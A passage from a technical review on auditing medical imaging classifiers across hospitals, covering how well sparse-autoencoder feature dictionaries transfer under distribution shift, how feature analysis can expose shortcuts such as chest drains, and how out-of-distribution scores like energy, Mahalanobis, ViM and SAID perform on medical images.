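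Both results concern reconstruction, and diagnostic accuracy can change independently of it. In the skin-lesion study, most source images showed naevi and most target images showed basal cell carcinoma. If each diagnosis activated its own direction equally strongly, and these directions were orthogonal, the leading direction would switch from naevi to carcinoma. With r = 1, the gap would rise from zero to its maximum of 1.41, although the classifier might be as accurate on each diagnosis as before. A real dictionary would probably already have an entry for carcinoma, but the gap compares only the r leading directions. Conversely, annotation shift can lower measured accuracy without changing the activations or, therefore, the gap.

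### Realigning a dictionary without labels

Lim and colleagues also propose a repair that needs about 2,000 activations from the new setting and no labels. The first step rotates the dictionary into the new active subspace, using the rotation that changes the entries least. The second step refits the entries to reconstruct the new activations, with a penalty for differing from the rotated version. The encoder stays fixed, so each input still activates the same features at the same strengths.

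They tested the method mainly on language models, with newer web pages, financial filings and prompts designed to elicit false statements as the shifts. To check whether a dictionary reflects what the model uses, they removed the 32 most important features and measured how far the model's score for its output fell. A larger fall counts as more faithful. These are the results for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the misleading prompts:

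| Dictionary | Faithfulness gap | Effect of removing 32 features |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitted only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated and refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

The full method did best, but closing the gap completely made the dictionary less faithful than if it had been left unchanged. An auditor therefore can't treat a small gap as proof that a dictionary describes the model.

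The features also have not been shown to keep their meaning. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a feature's meaning and effects can change even when its strength does not, because both depend on the directions that the method alters. Their guarantee covers projection loss, and nobody seems to have tried the method on a medical classifier. Because the encoder is fixed, the method cannot add a detector for a pattern that the original dictionary lacked.

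*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which sparse autoencoders also failed to recover familiar underlying factors when these occurred in new combinations. A slower method given the true dictionary recovered them almost perfectly, so the learned dictionaries were the main problem. The same failure might occur at a hospital where a familiar disease appears alongside an unfamiliar implant.

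### Dictionaries learned on medical images

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment with a general-purpose network. The researchers compared two encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers), the general-purpose DINOv3 and the biomedical BiomedParse. They used 909,873 CT and MRI slices from ten institutions and kept all the slices from three of those institutions for testing. They froze both encoders and trained dictionaries on the medical slices, using 32 combinations of settings for each encoder.

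| | DINOv3 | BiomedParse |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed (R²) | 0.65–0.84 | 0.89–0.94 |
| AUROC on anatomical tasks, full activations | 0.912 | 0.907 |
| AUROC with only ten features | about 0.75 | about 0.80 |
| Consistency of organs in a feature's top images | 0.36–0.71 | 0.04–0.39 |
| Automatic names matched correctly | 83 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

For the last row, an AI model wrote a description of each feature, and a separate run of the same model had to pick it out of five. Guessing would get about 20 of 100 right. Wesp and colleagues tested only the 100 most consistent features of each encoder, so the description of a typical feature is probably less reliable.

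DINOv3's features were easier to interpret even though its activations were harder to reconstruct. An encoder developed without a medical focus can evidently represent anatomy in a form that a dictionary can extract. The dataset excludes pathological cases, so whether this also holds for disease is unknown.

*CytoSAE* offers some evidence on whether a medical dictionary transfers between datasets. Dasdelen and colleagues ran it on two other collections of blood-cell images, 171,373 bone-marrow cells, and blood cells from 189 people, most of whom had acute myeloid leukaemia. The images that activated a given feature most strongly looked alike across datasets, and a simple classifier using the features distinguished four leukaemia subtypes and healthy donors about as well as an earlier deep network did. But the team judged the consistency by eye and from the strongest responses, which cannot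 show how often a feature misses its pattern or responds to something else.

Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) ran a stricter test in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*. They trained a dictionary of 2,048 features on a pathology network's activations for prostate biopsies, and used pathologists' outlines to name 69 of the features after glandular patterns. A second network then graded the cancer from all 2,048 features. They applied this system to biopsies that another group had scanned on three machines. Because the tissue is the same, differences between machines are almost entirely due to acquisition shift. Agreement with the pathologists is given below as Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

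| | Leica | Grundium | Hamamatsu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reconstruction error | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Named features' share of activation in tumour | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Agreement with pathologist 1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Agreement with pathologist 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The Hamamatsu scans had the lowest reconstruction error but the worst grading, so an auditor who monitored only reconstruction error would have missed the drop in agreement. The Leica agreement figures include 16 extra slides, but these could hardly account for a drop this large. The named features' share of activation also fell, which makes it a more promising warning sign than reconstruction error, though three scanners are too few to establish that.

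### Dictionaries learned on photographs

In all these experiments, the dictionary was learned from medical images. An auditor who wants to reuse a feature analysis made on ImageNet needs to know whether a dictionary learned from photographs works on clinical images. No published study appears to have run such a dictionary unchanged on clinical images. Researchers seem to retrain routinely. For instance, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) describes one dictionary for everyday photographs and another for skin lesions, each with its own encoder.

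The nearest direct tests stay within everyday subjects. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, trained dictionaries on ImageNet and on Open Images, a more varied collection of photographs, and tested each on the other. With their standard method and 32 active features per image, the share of variance reconstructed was:

| Encoder | Open Images, own dictionary | Open Images, ImageNet dictionary | ImageNet, own dictionary | ImageNet, Open Images dictionary |
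|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.700 | 0.694 | 0.775 | 0.670 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.685 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.628 |
| Supervised transformer | 0.659 | 0.632 | 0.776 | 0.678 |

The ImageNet dictionaries transferred well to Open Images. For CLIP, the score fell from 0.775 on ImageNet to 0.694 on Open Images, but a dictionary trained on Open Images scored only slightly higher there, so nearly all of the fall came from Open Images being harder to reconstruct. On ImageNet, the Open Images dictionaries scored 0.10 to 0.15 below the ImageNet ones, perhaps partly because they were trained on fewer than half as many images.

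*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tested images further from ordinary photographs. Dictionaries were trained on ImageNet, and classifiers fitted to their features were tested on other images of the same objects. With the encoder DINOv2, using dictionary features in place of the original activations raised accuracy from 62.2% to 63.4% on pencil sketches and from 58.2% to 61.8% on difficult photographs, but lowered it from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions. With a ResNet, dictionary features did worse on every test set. The original activations evidently contained information about the renditions that the ImageNet dictionary either lost or encoded in a form the classifier could not use.

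A CT slice differs from a photograph of a dog far more than a cartoon of a dog does, so there is little reason to expect features found on natural images to transfer easily. Transfer may also fail because the encoder never learned the clinical pattern, since no dictionary can recover a pattern that is absent from the activations. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) reports that earlier research linked some features of a pathology network to cell counts and did not find those features in a natural-image model.

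After fine-tuning, a dictionary published for the original ImageNet network applies only to the layers that the developers froze. If they fine-tuned every layer, an analyst has to learn a new dictionary, even to describe how the network now processes photographs.

### Why good reconstruction does not show completeness

A dictionary that reconstructs 99% of the activation energy can still miss what matters most, because energy is a poor guide to importance. Suppose 99% of the energy lies along a direction for breast density and 1% along a direction for spiculated margins, and the classifier diagnoses cancer from the margins alone. A dictionary with only the density entry reconstructs 99% of the energy and, with r = 1, has a faithfulness gap of zero, but it omits the direction the classifier uses for the diagnosis.

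Variance can be even more concentrated in real networks. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies models in which a single direction accounts for up to 99.9% of the variance. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If the other directions together hold 0.12% of the variance, missing a third of it leaves only 0.04% of the total unexplained.

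A dictionary can achieve a high reconstruction score even when the network is untrained. Wesp and colleagues repeated their experiment on a BiomedParse network with random weights. The dictionaries reconstructed up to 91.5% of the variance, but their features reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65 on the anatomical tasks. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with the dictionaries themselves, in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

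Dictionaries also differ between training runs. In the models that Delisle and Tan studied, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. They reduced this difference between runs by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards, which raised the share of top features that two runs had in common from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

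Differences between dictionaries can affect what an analyst concludes about cause and effect. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) examined a network that underestimates a galaxy's brightness when an accompanying mask marks the wrong position. He trained 15 dictionaries and tested whether adding their most relevant directions to the activations would restore the estimate. They restored between 26% and 75% of the loss. Three dictionaries that differed only in their random seed restored 63%, 64% and 46%. The dictionary with the best reconstruction restored 54%, and the one that restored the most had worse reconstruction than average. Adding the difference between the average activations under correct and displaced masks restored 64%, which beat 13 of the 15 dictionaries. This was one astronomical model, and the size of the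 spread may not carry over to medical classifiers, but an audit based on a single dictionary cannot show whether it does.

The prostate study's results on stability are more encouraging. Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated the naming step seven times, three of them with newly trained dictionaries. For five of the six glandular patterns, the AUROC for locating the pattern varied by less than 0.01. For comedonecrosis, dead tissue inside a tumour gland, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.86. Pathologists' labels guided each run, so groups of features can detect the same pattern reliably even if the individual dictionary entries differ.

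The same study shows how to check whether named features account for a diagnosis. Removing the 16 features named for Gleason pattern 3, the least aggressive of the three cancer patterns, eliminated 98% of the areas graded as pattern 3. Removing the 34 features named for pattern 4 eliminated only 49% of the pattern 4 areas. Removing random sets of unnamed features, matched for number and activity, had much smaller effects. A few features can therefore control most of the output, but for pattern 4, much of the network's evidence was in unnamed features.

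### A transfer test for auditors

An auditor with access to the classifier's weights could run the missing experiment on unlabelled images from the new hospital, with some help from an expert in naming features:

1. Train dictionaries on the same layer of the deployed classifier from three sets of images: photographs, the original hospital's images and the new hospital's images. Use equal numbers of images and several random seeds for each set.
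2. Run every dictionary on new-hospital patients whom none of them has seen. Compare reconstruction errors with those of the new hospital's own dictionary, since some images are simply harder to reconstruct. Measure the error outside the dominant direction separately.
3. Replace the activations with their reconstructions, let the classifier finish, and count how many diagnoses change.
4. Show an expert new-hospital images on which a named feature is strong, weak or inactive, without revealing which is which. Ask whether the named pattern is present.
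5. Suppress the features that mattered most at the original hospital, and compare the effect on the diagnosis with the effect there and with that of equally active random features.

Suppose that, in the third step, the new hospital's own dictionary changes 20 of 1,000 diagnoses and the photograph dictionary changes 150. The photograph dictionary then fails to account for the classifier's decision in at least 15% of cases, so audit coverage from its features is at most 85%. Coverage could be much lower, since a diagnosis can stay the same after the replacement even if the feature names are wrong.

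If the photograph dictionary fails and the new hospital's own dictionary does well, the auditor can switch to the hospital's dictionary, but has to name its features and test their effects from scratch. If both do badly, the problem may be the dictionary method or the chosen layer, and more images may not help.

Where possible, the auditor should include tissue or patients imaged on both hospitals' machines, as in the prostate study. A change in the features then can't be due to a different mix of patients. Some of these images also need expert diagnoses, because only the pathologists' grades showed how much accuracy the system had lost on the Hamamatsu scans.

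## Can feature analysis find the cues that will fail elsewhere?

Much of the concern about shortcuts in medical imaging goes back to *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. A network trained on images from both sites had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images pooled from the two. Its AUROC was much lower within each site, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. On the Indiana images, it was 0.815.

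The pooled figure is so high because the hospital is a good predictor of the diagnosis and networks can easily recognise it from the X-ray. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network that the team trained to recognise the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai.

To find out whether pneumonia networks exploit such differences, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each site. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied how the cases were divided between the sites. An earlier version of the study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), gives the AUROC for each set:

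| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | New images from both sites | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the rates differed, the better the networks scored on the two training sites, but none of this improvement carried over to Indiana. It is less certain whether unequal rates made the networks worse in Indiana, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the best and worst results overlap.

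Some of the cues were hard for people to notice. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left or right differed between hospitals, but most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify the site even without a token. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished emergency department X-rays from inpatient ones with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues discovered this only by looking through the images by hand.

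### The chest drain

The best-known shortcut in chest radiology is the drain that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewing the errors of a network trained on the NIH images noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. After labelling the drains in the test set, the team measured an AUROC of 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUROC of 0.87 hid the problem because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains. Patients without a drain most need the diagnosis, since nobody has treated them yet.

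The same team tried to automate the search by clustering the network's activations and comparing error rates between clusters. Among X-rays of collapsed lungs, 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster showed drains, so an analyst who viewed the two clusters would probably have noticed the drains. On X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, the method barely separated the subgroups the team already knew about.

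*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) applied newer search methods of this type to two chest X-ray collections and again identified drains as a cue. In one collection, a network had detected collapsed lungs significantly better in one sex than in the other. The gap was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data for drains. Much of the apparent sex difference was therefore a difference in treatment.

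All these searches start from errors, so they need labelled images where the shortcut has already failed. Feature analysis could in principle find a shortcut earlier, using source images that the classifier still gets right.

### Encoding and reliance

A network encodes a cue if someone can read the cue from its activations. Its diagnosis relies on the cue if changing the cue alone would change the diagnosis. To judge how a classifier will do at a new hospital, auditors need evidence of reliance, but a feature dictionary mainly gives evidence of encoding.

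Suppose that two numbers summarise each X-ray: a is 1 if the lung has collapsed, and d is 1 if there is a drain. Two classifiers use the same numbers and diagnose a collapsed lung when their score is above zero:

| Patient | a | d | Classifier A: 2a − 1 | Classifier B: 0.5a + 1.5d − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No collapse, no drain | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
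| No collapse, drain | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

If the source data contain only the first two types of patient, the classifiers give identical scores on every image. Both encode the drain perfectly. But setting d to zero leaves A's score unchanged and lowers B's by 1.5, so only B relies on the drain.

An auditor can make this kind of intervention on the image or on the activations. For images, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious score. Let f(x) be the classifier's diagnosis for image x, let x′ be the same image with the cue added, and let j be the diagnosis that goes with the cue in the training data. The score is

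P[f(x′) = j | f(x) ≠ j]

This quantity is the share of images that switch to diagnosis j when someone adds the cue. Pasting a hospital tag onto an X-ray is easy, but adding a realistic drain is harder, and a crude edit may change the classifier's diagnosis for some other reason. Suppressing a feature in the activations avoids editing the image, but the feature may also carry information about the disease. The experiment with pneumonia rates changed the training data instead, so it tested what a training procedure tends to produce rather than what one trained classifier does.

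The benchmark of Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, shows that encoding and reliance can come apart in practice. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on X-rays chosen so that 95% fitted a pattern linking effusion to one sex. One remedy was rebalancing, which repeats the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis until the link disappears. Another was to split the network's last activations into one part for the disease and one for sex, and to penalise any statistical dependence between the parts:

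loss = classification error + λ D(z₁, z₂)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two parts. D can be, for instance, their distance correlation, which is zero only if they are independent.

| Training | AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC, link reversed | Sex read correctly from the disease part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalanced | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Rebalanced, with distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

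Guessing would give 50% in the last column. The rebalanced network still encoded sex in the activations it used to detect the disease, but when the link between sex and disease was reversed, it performed about as well as the network that encoded almost no trace of sex in those activations. An auditor who rejected every network that encodes sex would have had little reason for rejecting this one.

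Encoding was more harmful on retinal scans with an artificial filter as the cue. After rebalancing, the filter was readable 80% of the time and the AUROC with the link reversed was 0.90, although this AUROC varied a lot between training runs. After adding distance correlation, the filter was readable 55% of the time and the AUROC was 0.98.

The standard network's shortcut was also hard to detect. The network's AUROC was 0.79 on both the ordinary test and a test with no link between sex and effusion, and it fell below chance only when Müller and Berens reversed the link. They could reverse it because they knew the cue and had a label for it on every image. They also warn that a network may switch to another shortcut once one is removed.

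### A search without drain labels

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested whether a feature dictionary can expose an unlabelled shortcut. Their test case was again the chest drain. They selected 1,152 training images, each from a different patient, from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Half showed a collapsed lung with a drain and half showed neither, so the classifier could learn to predict the labels from either the disease or the drain.

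The classifier consisted of a frozen encoder, RAD-DINO, and one trainable linear layer. The search and the correction went as follows:

1. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on RAD-DINO's activations, which gave a dictionary of 12,288 features.
2. They kept the 120 features that best separated collapsed lungs from the other training images.
3. For each feature, they showed a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the five training images that activated it most strongly, with the active region highlighted. The model rated from 0 to 10 how far the feature marked a spurious cue. It received no drain labels.
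4. They kept the features with a rating of at least 8 and used them to score another 600 X-rays. They paired high-scoring with low-scoring images of the same diagnosis, and computed up to eight directions in which the activations of the pairs differed.
5. They retrained the linear layer on the original 1,152 images, with a penalty for relying on those directions.

They ran the search with two prompts. One explained the drain problem and asked for tubes and lines, which yielded 24 features. The other asked for anything that is not itself evidence of a collapsed lung, which yielded 38 features, 18 of which the first prompt had also found. This more general prompt picked up electrode leads, printed text and image borders as well as drains. The search clearly found the drain with either prompt, since the eight directions together captured over 96% of the squared length of a drain direction computed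 from drain labels.

The main outcome was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of collapsed lung (present or absent) and drain (present or absent). It was 33.3% before the correction, compared with 56.0% when the same layer was trained on equal numbers of all four combinations. When Fel and colleagues used the direction from actual drain labels, every type of penalty closed most of this gap. With the language model's features, several types matched or exceeded 56.0%.

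The test set had 100 patients, 25 in each group, so an accuracy of 56% in one group has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. Averaging over three training runs, as the researchers did, does not reduce this uncertainty, because the patients stay the same. The results are therefore too imprecise to show that the correction beats balanced training. An accuracy of 56% is also poor in itself, since random guessing would reach about 50%.

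The correction also depended on drain labels in ways that an auditor might not be able to copy. The researchers computed the directions from 600 X-rays, 150 for each combination of collapsed lung and drain status, and tuned the penalty on another 100 patients, 25 for each combination. Both sets included collapsed lungs without drains, so nobody could assemble either one from a hospital archive in which every collapsed lung had a drain. The language model rated the features without labels, but turning its ratings into this correction required images in which the shortcut fails.

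The drain was also a known cue. Radiologists had described it years earlier, so the language model's training data may well have included it, and even the general prompt listed medical devices among its examples of spurious cues. Both the encoder and the dictionary were trained on chest X-rays. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a medical dictionary can locate a familiar shortcut that is common in the source images, but it did not test a dictionary trained on photographs or a cue that nobody had thought of.

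### Masking scanner features

A shortcut can also come from the scanner. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, tried to remove scanner differences from a network that predicts whether prostate cancer will return within five years of surgery. They had 8,141 images from each of two scanners, taken of the same tissue samples. They trained a dictionary of 3,840 features on images from both, then trained a simple classifier to tell the scanners apart. They treated the features with the largest weights towards the second scanner as scanner features, set them to zero, and trained the relapse predictor on images from the first scanner only.

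They tested the result on both scanners and on four protocols that neither the dictionary nor the predictor had met in training. These protocols, labelled spot, thin, thick and long, differ in how the laboratory prepared or digitised the tissue. The table gives the AUROC for relapse:

| | Original activations | Dictionary, nothing masked | 256 features masked | 3,500 features masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
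| Two familiar scanners, average | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| Spot | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
| Thin | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Thick | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| Long | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |
| Four unseen protocols, average | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |

The best average on the unseen protocols is less than 0.01 above the average for the original activations, and it required masking 3,500 of the 3,840 features. So many features probably aren't all specific to a scanner. The gain may come partly from giving the predictor fewer inputs. Masking 3,500 randomly chosen features would settle this, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

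An auditor would also have to choose how many features to mask. Masking 256 worked best on the familiar scanners, but it gave 0.610 on the unseen protocols, slightly worse than masking none. The auditor would have needed patients' outcomes under the new protocols to learn that masking 3,500 was better.

The classifier did worse on thin sections with the dictionary than without it, however many features the team masked. Most of this loss occurred before any masking, so the dictionary had probably failed to represent something useful in those images. Witte and colleagues suggest that some new protocols involve factors that their scanner features do not capture. This is plausible, because they found those features by comparing two scanners they already had. An auditor at the original hospital usually has no images from the new hospital's scanner to use in such a comparison.

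### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who is not looking for it. They planted cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. Each cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and always accompanied one class. They counted a network as relying on a cue if its spurious score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every cue.

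They first examined heat maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction. The maps usually highlighted the tag when the image contained it, but they also tended to do so for clean networks, which did not use the tag. A bright spot on a tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. The blur was hard to detect in any of the maps.

If the inspected images lack the cue, an analyst can detect the problem only if the affected network's maps look odd in some other way. The researchers measured how similar the maps from affected and clean networks were on such images. For the hand X-rays and the tag, three of the four heat-map methods had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, within the 0.2 to 0.4 range that the researchers regard as weak, and the fourth had 0.75. So the maps did differ for most methods, but an auditor normally has no clean network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence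 Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about the ability of some explanation methods to detect unknown cues, but it also relies on comparisons between affected and clean networks.

The team also tested concept activation, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the analyst defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the analyst tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but struggled with the blur even when the analyst tested for it. When the analyst tested only clinical concepts, the researchers found no statistically distinguishable difference between the results for affected and clean networks.

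Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, judged whether to recommend a dog-breed classifier. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median answers for classifiers that relied on a planted cue:

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
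| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only participants who knew about the possible cues and saw concept activation explanations tended to reject the classifier. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better than these participants did with images of dogs.

One advantage of a feature dictionary over the methods in this study is that nobody has to name a concept before the search starts. The experiment with the general prompt suggests that this helps for visible objects such as drains and leads. It may help less with blur, sharpness or noise, which have no specific location to highlight for an analyst. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes networks to ignore nuisance variation, which is a further difficulty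 for searches that cluster activations. For example, if blur hides a small lesion, the image may produce much the same activations as one of a healthy patient. The classifier then makes an error, but nothing in the activations sets the image apart.

### Cues that the source images lack

Every search described here ranks or names features by their activity on some set of images. If those images come from the original hospital, the search cannot assess a cue that first appears at the new one.

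An implant that only the new hospital uses may have no entry in the dictionary, because training never rewarded one. If an entry does exist, it is inactive on every source image, so an expert or a language model has no strongly activating images to view. It also cannot pass the step that picks features by how well they separate sick from healthy patients, since a feature that is always zero has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The implant may instead activate an entry that already has a reassuring name, such as "edge of the lung", and the auditor would count that entry as evidence of disease.

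Ranking features by AUROC is also likely to miss rare cues. Suppose a feature is active in 1% of the sick source patients and in none of the healthy ones. A random sick patient then scores higher than a random healthy one 1% of the time and ties otherwise, so the AUROC is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. Such a feature would be unlikely to rank among the top 120 of 12,288 features. If half of the new hospital's images contain the cue, it could affect thousands of diagnoses.

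A classifier can still respond to a cue that was inactive at the source. With a linear last layer, each ordinary training step changes the weights by adding multiples of the source images' activations. If the implant moves activations in a direction at right angles to all of those, these steps never change the weight along that direction. The weight keeps its random starting value unless the developers use weight decay, which shrinks it towards zero. The implant can therefore raise or lower the score for an unrelated disease, which is a form of the underspecification described earlier.

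A clean search result can therefore add to audit coverage only for target images whose cues occurred often enough in the images the auditor searched. Running unlabelled images from the new hospital through the same dictionary would extend the search to features that are newly active there. The auditor could suppress each of these features and count how many diagnoses change, which would test the classifier's reliance on them without labels. But the auditor could not use the label-based ranking that reduced 12,288 features to 120. Someone would also have to diagnose the affected patients independently to determine whether each changed diagnosis is a correction or a new mistake.

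## Do out-of-distribution scores chosen on natural images work on medical images?

To build an OOD map, an auditor gives each image x a score g(x) and sets the threshold τ using familiar images:

familiar if g(x) ≥ τ, otherwise unfamiliar

*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) describes the usual choice of the threshold τ, which is the value that accepts 95% of familiar images. With this threshold, the map raises a false alarm on about 5% of familiar images, whichever score it uses. The share of unfamiliar images it catches depends on the score and has no guaranteed minimum.

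Researchers mostly report how well a score ranks familiar images above unfamiliar ones as an AUROC in per cent, where 50 is chance. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images catches only about 10% of unfamiliar images at an AUROC of 60, about 34% at 81, and about 95% at 99.

### Scores from the network's output

The oldest common score is the maximum softmax probability, max p(c), which is the classifier's confidence in its diagnosis. It relies on the classifier being less confident about unfamiliar images. Softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores, so their overall level has no effect. The class scores 2, 1, 0 and 0 from the earlier softmax example give a confidence of 61%, and so do 12, 11, 10 and 10.

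The energy score takes the level into account:

E(x) = −T log Σ_c exp(s_c / T)

Here s_c is the network's score for diagnosis c, and T is a constant. An image with lower energy counts as more familiar, on the idea that training raises the scores of familiar images. With T = 1, the two examples have energies of −2.49 and −12.49, so the second image counts as more familiar. A variant called DICE discards the last-layer weights that contribute least on familiar images before computing the energy.

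### Scores from the activations

The other scores measure how far an image's activations lie from those of the training images. For the Mahalanobis distance, the auditor computes the mean activation μ_c for each diagnosis and one covariance matrix Σ for all of them. An image with activation h has the squared distance

d(x, c) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

from diagnosis c, and the score is minus the smallest of these distances.

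Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar images vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have mean (0, 0) and variances 9 and 0.25. In ordinary distance, the point (3, 0) is twice as far from the mean as (0, 1.5). With Σ⁻¹, however, the squared distance is 3²/9 = 1 for the first point and 1.5²/0.25 = 9 for the second, because they are one and three standard deviations from the mean.

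The nearest-neighbour score scales each activation to length 1 and uses the Euclidean distance to the k-th closest training activation. It requires no assumption about the shape of the familiar region, but the auditor has to store the training activations.

A score called Residual looks only at the directions in which familiar images vary least, and measures how far an activation extends along them. If the second direction is the only one it keeps, the point (3, 0) has a residual of 0 and the point (0, 1.5) has a residual of 1.5. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, turns the residual r(x) into an extra class score, as if for a diagnosis of "none of these", and compares it with the real ones:

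ViM(x) = a‖r(x)‖ − log Σ_c exp(s_c)

The constant a, which comes from the training data, puts the residual on the same scale as the class scores. A higher out-of-distribution score means the image is less familiar. An image can therefore look unfamiliar because its activation extends in an unusual direction or because no diagnosis gets a high score.

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, borrowed an idea from software testing. Code that no test has run may contain bugs, and by analogy a network may make mistakes when its neurons are in states that training images rarely produce. They define the state of neuron i, with output z_i, as

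ẑ_i = σ(z_i × ∂KL(u‖p)/∂z_i)

KL(u‖p) measures how far the predicted probabilities p are from a uniform guess u, so its gradient reflects the neuron's influence on the classifier's confidence. The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If κ_i is the density of this neuron's states on the training images, the neuron's coverage is

Φ_i = min(κ_i(ẑ_i), r) / r

and the score is the average over all neurons. With r = 2, a state with a density of 0.5 has a coverage of 0.25, and any state with a density of at least 2 has full coverage. This is a different quantity from audit coverage, since it says nothing about whether the classifier is right on images with well-covered states. It also treats each neuron separately, so a new combination of common states can get a perfect score.

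On average, this score beat 21 earlier methods on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, but some individual results were weak. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 93 for handwritten digits and 73 for photographs of places, where nine of the twelve other methods in the same table did better. Neither of the large medical comparisons described below includes this score.

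### What a COVID image set can show

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes SAID, a score that uses feature dictionaries from several layers of a classifier. For each layer l, its developers average the feature strengths of the training images in each class. A new image with feature strengths z_l gets the cosine similarity between z_l and the average for its predicted class, μ_l:

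g_l(x) = (z_l · μ_l) / (‖z_l‖ ‖μ_l‖)

The final score is the mean over the layers. Cosine similarity ignores the total strength of the features, so the score depends on which features are active and in what proportions.

The main experiment uses ImageNet as the in-distribution data, and its out-of-distribution data include medical images from COVID-19 patients. SAID separated these images from ImageNet with an AUROC of 98.1 using a transformer and 97.6 using a ResNet-50. It did much worse on photographs of objects that closely resemble ImageNet's classes (the SSB-Hard dataset), with an AUROC of 72.6 using the transformer and 64.3 using the ResNet-50.

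The COVID result shows that the score can tell medical images from photographs, but it does not show whether the score can tell one hospital's images from another's. A simple check for colour would probably also separate X-rays from most photographs, but it could not distinguish between two hospitals whose X-rays are all grey.

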